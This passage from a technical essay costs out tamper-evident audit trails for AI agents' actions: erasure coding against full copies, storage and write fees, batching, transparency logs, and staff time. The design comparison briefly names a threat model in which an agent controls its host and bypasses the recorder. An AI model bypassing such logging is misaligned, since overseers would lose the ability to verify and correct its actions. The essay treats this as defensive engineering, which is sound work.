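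*Selective Deletion in a Blockchain* (Hillmann, Knüpfer and colleagues, 2021) describes another way to allow deletion, with logging and auditing as its main example. A group of trusted nodes approves each signed deletion request, and users can normally delete only their own entries. When the chain becomes too long, the nodes copy the oldest entries, except those marked for deletion, into a new summary block at the end and discard the old blocks.

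This removes the data completely, but it is a bad fit for an audit trail. The nodes never copy the deletion requests into a summary block, so the evidence of the deletion eventually disappears too. A later auditor can't tell an approved deletion from a record that never existed. Erasure can also be slow, because an entry stays on the chain until it is among the oldest.

### Every copy has to go

Redundancy protects a record from anyone who wants to destroy it, including an operator with a good legal reason. If four custodians hold unencrypted fragments of r4 and any two can restore it, at least three must delete their fragments to erase it. If the code covers the whole trail, destroying enough fragments to erase r4 would destroy other records too.

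The recorder can avoid this by encrypting each record before coding it. Destroying one key then makes every fragment and backup of r4 useless at once, even on write-once storage that refuses to delete anything. But the key needs protection against accidental loss, so the problem of redundancy returns on a smaller scale:

| How custodians hold the key | Losses it survives | Custodians a thief has to rob | Custodians that have to delete |
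|---|---|---|---|
| One copy | None | 1 | 1 |
| Three full copies | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Three shares, any two of which restore it | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The shares are a reasonable compromise for most records. With three full copies, r4 stays readable if even one custodian forgets to delete its copy.

Unencrypted copies are harder to erase. Engineers may have an ordinary log for debugging, and the database server may have stored the same error message in its own log. An auditor who received r4's key during an earlier investigation may have saved the decrypted text. When an organisation erases data, the GDPR generally requires it to tell everyone who received that data, so the operator needs a list of who received what. It can record each disclosure in the audit trail, which would also show later auditors who has read the record.

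No calculation can prove that a custodian or an auditor has deleted every copy. A spot check can show that someone still has a fragment, but a failed check doesn't show that they deleted it, because they may have kept it and refused to answer. For this part of an erasure, the operator has to rely on contracts and on choosing custodians likely to honour them.

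## What does the protection cost?

Suppose an operator's agents write a million 10 KB decision records a day, and the operator keeps each record for 183 days, roughly the six-month minimum in the EU AI Act. That makes 10 GB a day, or 1.83 TB after 183 days. If the records must survive the loss of any two custodians, the operator could store three full copies, which would take up 5.49 TB. Five coded fragments, any three of which restore the data, would give the same protection in 3.05 TB, because each fragment is a third of the original size.

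### Copies or fragments

Backblaze has charged $6.95 per terabyte a month since May 2026. Wasabi's *May 2026* (2026) lists its own price as $7.99 from July and AWS's standard rate as $0.023 per gigabyte. Among European providers, Storadera announced a price of €7.95 from August (Kannisto, 2026, *Storadera Updates S3 Pricing*), and Clever Cloud announced €10 from December (Guillemet, 2026, *Cellar*). Google Cloud's hourly rate comes to about $0.02 per gigabyte a month (*Cloud Storage pricing*).

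| Provider | Price per TB | Three copies | Five fragments | Monthly saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backblaze | $6.95 | $38 | $21 | $17 |
| Storadera | €7.95 | €44 | €24 | €19 |
| Wasabi | $7.99 | $44 | $24 | $19 |
| Clever Cloud | €10 | €55 | €31 | €24 |
| Google Cloud | $20 | $110 | $61 | $49 |
| AWS | $23 | $126 | $70 | $56 |

These figures count a terabyte as 1,000 gigabytes. AWS and Google bill in slightly larger units, so their real totals would be about 7% lower. An operator should also spread the copies over several providers.

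Coding saves about $200 a year at one end of the table and $670 at the other. If an hour of skilled staff time costs $100 (an assumption used in all the estimates below), that pays for two to seven hours of work. An engineer could easily spend longer than that testing the coding software and checking that it can still read last year's fragments. For text records at this volume, full copies are the better choice.

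Rising hardware prices have little effect on this. Kannisto writes that large hard drives now cost more than three times what they did a year ago. Kovar (2026), in *NetApp Raises Storage Prices, Keystone Rates By Up To 35 Percent*, reports increases of up to 40% on one manufacturer's disk-based systems. But even if cloud storage prices tripled, coding would save at most about $2,000 a year.

Switching to a cheaper storage class is an easier way to save. Google's Coldline class, meant for data that customers rarely read, costs about $4 per terabyte a month, so three copies cost $22, compared with $61 for five fragments in the standard class. Coldline bills for at least 90 days, which adds nothing to the cost of a trail kept for 183 days. The even cheaper Archive class bills for at least 365 days, so the operator would pay for another six months after deleting each record.

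### When coding starts to pay

Suppose building and maintaining the coding software takes 200 hours a year and costs $20,000. For each terabyte in the original trail, coding saves 1.33 TB of storage, worth $111 a year at Backblaze's price or $368 at AWS's. Coding would break even with an original trail of about 180 TB on Backblaze or 54 TB on AWS. With a million records a day, those sizes correspond to average records of roughly 1 MB and 300 KB, respectively.

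Text records are far below this size, but records that include images or a model's full input could reach it. The sizes below are illustrative:

| Each record contains | Size | Whole trail | Yearly saving, Backblaze | Yearly saving, AWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 10 KB | 1.83 TB | $200 | $670 |
| A screenshot | 500 KB | 92 TB | $10,200 | $33,700 |
| The model's full context | 800 KB | 146 TB | $16,300 | $53,900 |
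| A minute of screen video | 7.5 MB | 1,373 TB | $153,000 | $505,000 |

The context is everything the model receives as input at one step. A context of 800 KB is about 200,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. Before coding these contexts, the operator should remove repeated text. Suppose a run has 100 steps and the context grows by 8 KB at each one. Storing the full context every time takes about 40 MB, while storing each new part once and referring to earlier parts by their hashes takes 0.8 MB. This saves about 98%, compared with the 44% that coding saves over storing three copies. Losing a part would then damage every later record that refers to it, so the custodians still need redundant copies.

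Video is the best candidate for coding, because there is so much of it and recording software has already compressed it.

### Many small records

The storage prices above are for a recorder that groups its records. If it codes each 10 KB record separately, it has to write five 3.3 KB fragments for each of a million records a day. Google charges $0.005 per thousand writes to standard storage in a single region, so writing the fragments would cost $750 a month, compared with $450 for three full copies. Coding would save $49 on storage but add $300 in write fees.

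Billing rules for cheaper storage classes make small fragments even less attractive. According to AWS's *Amazon S3*, the infrequent-access classes bill any object smaller than 128 KB as if it were 128 KB. Five fragments of one record would therefore be billed as 640 KB and three copies as 384 KB. In two of the archive classes, AWS adds 40 KB of metadata to each object, which brings the total to 217 KB for the fragments and 150 KB for the copies. In both cases, storing the fragments costs more than storing the copies, even though the code is meant to save space.

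Batching solves this but leaves new records exposed for longer, because no custodian has their contents until the batch is sealed. At a million records a day, the recorder writes an average of 11.6 per second:

| Records per batch | Time to fill | Monthly write fees, three copies | Monthly write fees, five fragments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.1 seconds | $450 | $750 |
| 100 | 9 seconds | $4.50 | $7.50 |
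| 1,000 | 86 seconds | $0.45 | $0.75 |
| 10,000 | 14 minutes | $0.05 | $0.08 |

There is little reason to wait longer than nine seconds, because larger batches save only a few dollars a month and a batch of 100 already gives fragments of about 333 KB, well above AWS's minimum. But agents don't work at a steady rate, as Bindschaedler and colleagues note about their own batches, so a batch may take much longer to fill at night. The recorder can limit the delay by sealing a batch after 100 records or ten seconds, whichever comes first.

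Even nine seconds may be too long to leave a record such as r5 exposed. The recorder could send each record's hash to a custodian immediately. This would add only 32 MB a day and would reveal that r5 had been deleted, but it would not restore the record. A better option would be for the custodian to run a small program that accepts each encrypted record as it arrives and groups the records before storing them. Records would then be exposed only while they are being sent, and the write fees would stay low.

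### Hashing, signing and anchoring

The Agent Flight Recorder takes 48 microseconds per record, so a million records a day take 48 seconds of processor time. Its test records were much shorter than 10 KB, but longer ones would still need only minutes. With batches of 100 records, it signs 10,000 checkpoints a day, which Ma and Tsudik's fastest signature scheme would do in under a minute, even on the old laptop they used. Processor time would matter more if the operator also logged system calls, although Mishra and Sekar put Nitro's overhead at only about 6%.

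Publishing the checkpoints can cost more than storing the records. At a million records a day, the Flight Recorder's price of $2.30 per 100,000 records comes to about $690 a month, 18 times the price of three copies at Backblaze. The operator doesn't have to publish a checkpoint for every batch, since each checkpoint covers all the earlier ones. Publishing one a minute would cost about $100 a month under the same assumptions. Sending every batch's signed checkpoint to a customer or an insurer instead would cost almost nothing.

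### Reading and repairing the trail

Audits are cheap unless the auditor needs the whole trail. At Google's internet rate of $0.12 per gigabyte, downloading one day's records costs $1.20 and downloading all 1.83 TB costs about $220. Reading from Coldline adds $0.02 per gigabyte. Wasabi doesn't charge for downloads within its fair-use limits, and Backblaze allows free downloads up to three times the stored data.

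With full copies, an auditor who wants only r5 can request 10 KB. With coded batches, the auditor may first have to download three 333 KB fragments to restore the batch. The extra download is small, but it makes random checks less convenient. A code that keeps the original data in order in the first three fragments avoids the problem as long as the fragment containing r5 survives.

Coding doesn't reduce the cost of repair either. Replacing a lost full copy requires transferring 1.83 TB from another custodian. A custodian's fragments take up only 0.61 TB, but rebuilding them with an ordinary code requires reading three surviving fragments of every batch, which is also 1.83 TB. Either repair costs about $165 at AWS's rate of $0.09 per gigabyte. With five custodians instead of three, there are also more opportunities for one to lose data.

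Checking for damage before it spreads is inexpensive. AWS recomputes the checksums of stored objects for $0.004 per gigabyte, plus $1 per million objects and $0.25 per job. Checking one copy of the trail would cost about $9 if each object held 100 records, or about $190 if each held only one.

### What it costs to run a transparency log

Let's Encrypt's older certificate logs cost nearly $1 million a year in cloud services, according to Aas. The databases were the biggest expense. Each held six months of certificates, took up 7 to 10 TB, and needed large, fast servers. The logs also had a cache in cloud storage, so Let's Encrypt was storing the data twice.

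Merklemap disputes that such a log has to be this expensive. It calculates that 20 TB of database storage costs $27,600 a year at AWS's published rate, and that the whole database infrastructure shouldn't cost more than $100,000 to $200,000 on AWS or $20,000 on dedicated hardware. Aas's figure is better evidence of what Let's Encrypt paid. But if Merklemap's estimate is about right, much of the expense came from using cloud databases, and switching to tiles was only one way to reduce it.

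Tiles have nevertheless made logs much cheaper to run. McPherrin (2025), in *Reflections on a Year of Sunlight*, reports that one server comfortably handled all the writes to each of Let's Encrypt's three experimental logs, even though Let's Encrypt issues most of the world's publicly trusted certificates. Valsorda, in *You Should Run a Certificate Transparency Log*, puts the cost of running the Tuscolo log at $10,000 a year, including hardware, data-centre space and bandwidth. Valsorda considers the server larger than necessary and recommends only four processor cores, 2 GB of memory and 1 to 3 TB of storage. McPherrin expected Let's Encrypt's tile-based logs to cost more than Tuscolo but far less than its old logs. Sigstore also moved its log of software signatures to tiles partly to lower running costs, according to *Rekor v2 GA*.

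The operator in the example would need even less. It adds 183 million records in six months, while the largest certificate log covering six months has had 1.93 billion entries. If the operator's log contains only hashes, the whole tree takes up about 12 GB. The log would also have only a handful of readers, whereas Tuscolo sends out 400 to 800 megabits per second. The $10,000 is therefore a cautious estimate for hosting, but it doesn't include wages.

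Certificate logs also need few staff. They must be available 99% of the time over three months, which allows almost 22 hours of downtime. Valsorda thinks one person working business hours can probably manage this. A log that an agent's gateway must reach before every irreversible action would need much better availability, and perhaps someone on call at night.

Valsorda warns that backups are useless for restoring a certificate log, because an old backup would return the log to an earlier state and break promises already made. Restoring last night's backup of an agent log would similarly contradict every checkpoint that custodians had received since. The operator therefore needs storage that doesn't lose accepted records, or custodians who can return the missing ones.

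### People cost more than storage

Independent custodians may be hard to find. Valsorda describes the list of certificate log operators as "uncomfortably short", even though billions of devices depend on them. De Greef (2025), in *I'd like to explore running a Sunlight CT server*, told a prospective operator that a log is a public good that has some marketing value but no direct way to make money. A private audit trail lacks even that appeal, so the AI agent's operator will probably have to pay custodians or choose organisations with their own interest in the records, such as an insurer or a major customer.

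The storage prices don't include this independence, since somebody outside the company has to own at least some of the accounts.

The operator also has to rehearse recovery. In a useful rehearsal, the staff pick a random batch, pretend that two custodians are unavailable, restore the records from the third and compare them with a checkpoint. They should also decrypt a few records to check that the keys still work.

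False alarms also take up staff time. Suppose one batch in 100,000 fails its check for an innocent reason, such as a crash. At 10,000 batches a day, there will be a false alarm about every ten days, or 36 a year. If someone tampers with the trail once every five years, staff will investigate about 180 false alarms for every genuine one.

A format change can cause far more alarms at once. If a software update changes how the recorder writes dates, and the verifier converts old records to the new form before hashing them, every old record will appear altered, and a record that had been tampered with would be very hard to notice among the false alarms. The operator can prevent this by including a format version in each record, keeping the old verification rules, and testing each update on a set of stored records.

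Some of the checking is easy to automate. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) describes a ready-made workflow that lets anyone with a GitHub account monitor a log of software signatures. A similar program could confirm that each agent checkpoint extends the last. But a person still has to investigate the alerts and judge whether a correctly logged deletion should have happened.

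The hours below are assumptions for a moderately careful operator:

| Work | Hours a year | Cost at $100 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Finding custodians and managing their contracts | 60 | $6,000 |
| Four recovery rehearsals | 32 | $3,200 |
| 36 false alarms at two hours each | 72 | $7,200 |
| An outside reviewer for three hours a week | 156 | $15,600 |
| Maintaining the recorder, gateway and keys | 80 | $8,000 |
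| Total | 400 | $40,000 |

Storing three copies at Backblaze costs about $460 a year, so staff account for almost 99% of the total cost. Even if they worked only a quarter of the estimated hours, staff would still cost about 20 times as much as storage.

### Three designs compared

A minimal design has a hash chain, a recorder that runs under a separate account, and a signed checkpoint sent to a customer every minute. It also sends a second copy of the records to another storage provider, using credentials that can add records but not delete them. The two copies cost about $300 a year, and 40 hours of maintenance cost $4,000.

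The middle design keeps three encrypted copies of the records, two of them with outside custodians. A gateway on a separate machine holds the agent's passwords and records each action before it runs. The operator also pays for the 400 hours of work described above.

The full design adds a transparency log with witnesses, an anchor on a blockchain every minute, and remote attestation of the gateway. Staff regularly compare the trail with records from outside services, and someone is always available to investigate alarms. This might take 1,500 hours a year, plus about $11,000 for the log and the anchors. These totals exclude initial development.

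| | Minimal | Middle | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost | $4,300 | $40,500 | $162,000 |
| Careless operator | Exposes a loss, and repairs it if the second copy survives | Repairs it even if the operator wipes its own copies | Same, with a faster response |
| Agent that controls its host | Exposes changes to records older than the last checkpoint, but the agent can bypass the recorder | Blocks most bypasses and protects records written during the run | Also reveals some bypasses through outside records |
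| Dishonest operator | Exposes later changes, but the contents may be gone | Preserves the contents outside the operator's control | Makes false and missing records harder to hide |

The minimal design gives the most protection per dollar, because a checkpoint every minute costs almost nothing and makes past records much harder to alter. The next $36,000 or so mainly pays for people who can restore the records and notice problems. That expense is easy to justify for agents that can delete customer data or move money, since a single incident like the one at PocketOS could cost more.

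The last $121,500 mostly protects outsiders from the operator and from custodians who might collude with it. An operator that only wants to investigate its own agents has little reason to pay this much. A bank that lets another company's agents make payments might insist on this protection, and could reasonably pay part of the cost.

Most of these costs hardly depend on the number of records. A small company with 1,000 records a day would avoid nearly all of the storage bill but still have to find custodians, rehearse recovery and pay a reviewer. It could share the expense with other companies if they hired one outside firm to hold their copies and check their trails. Each company would need its own encryption keys, and a mistake by the firm could affect all of them at once.
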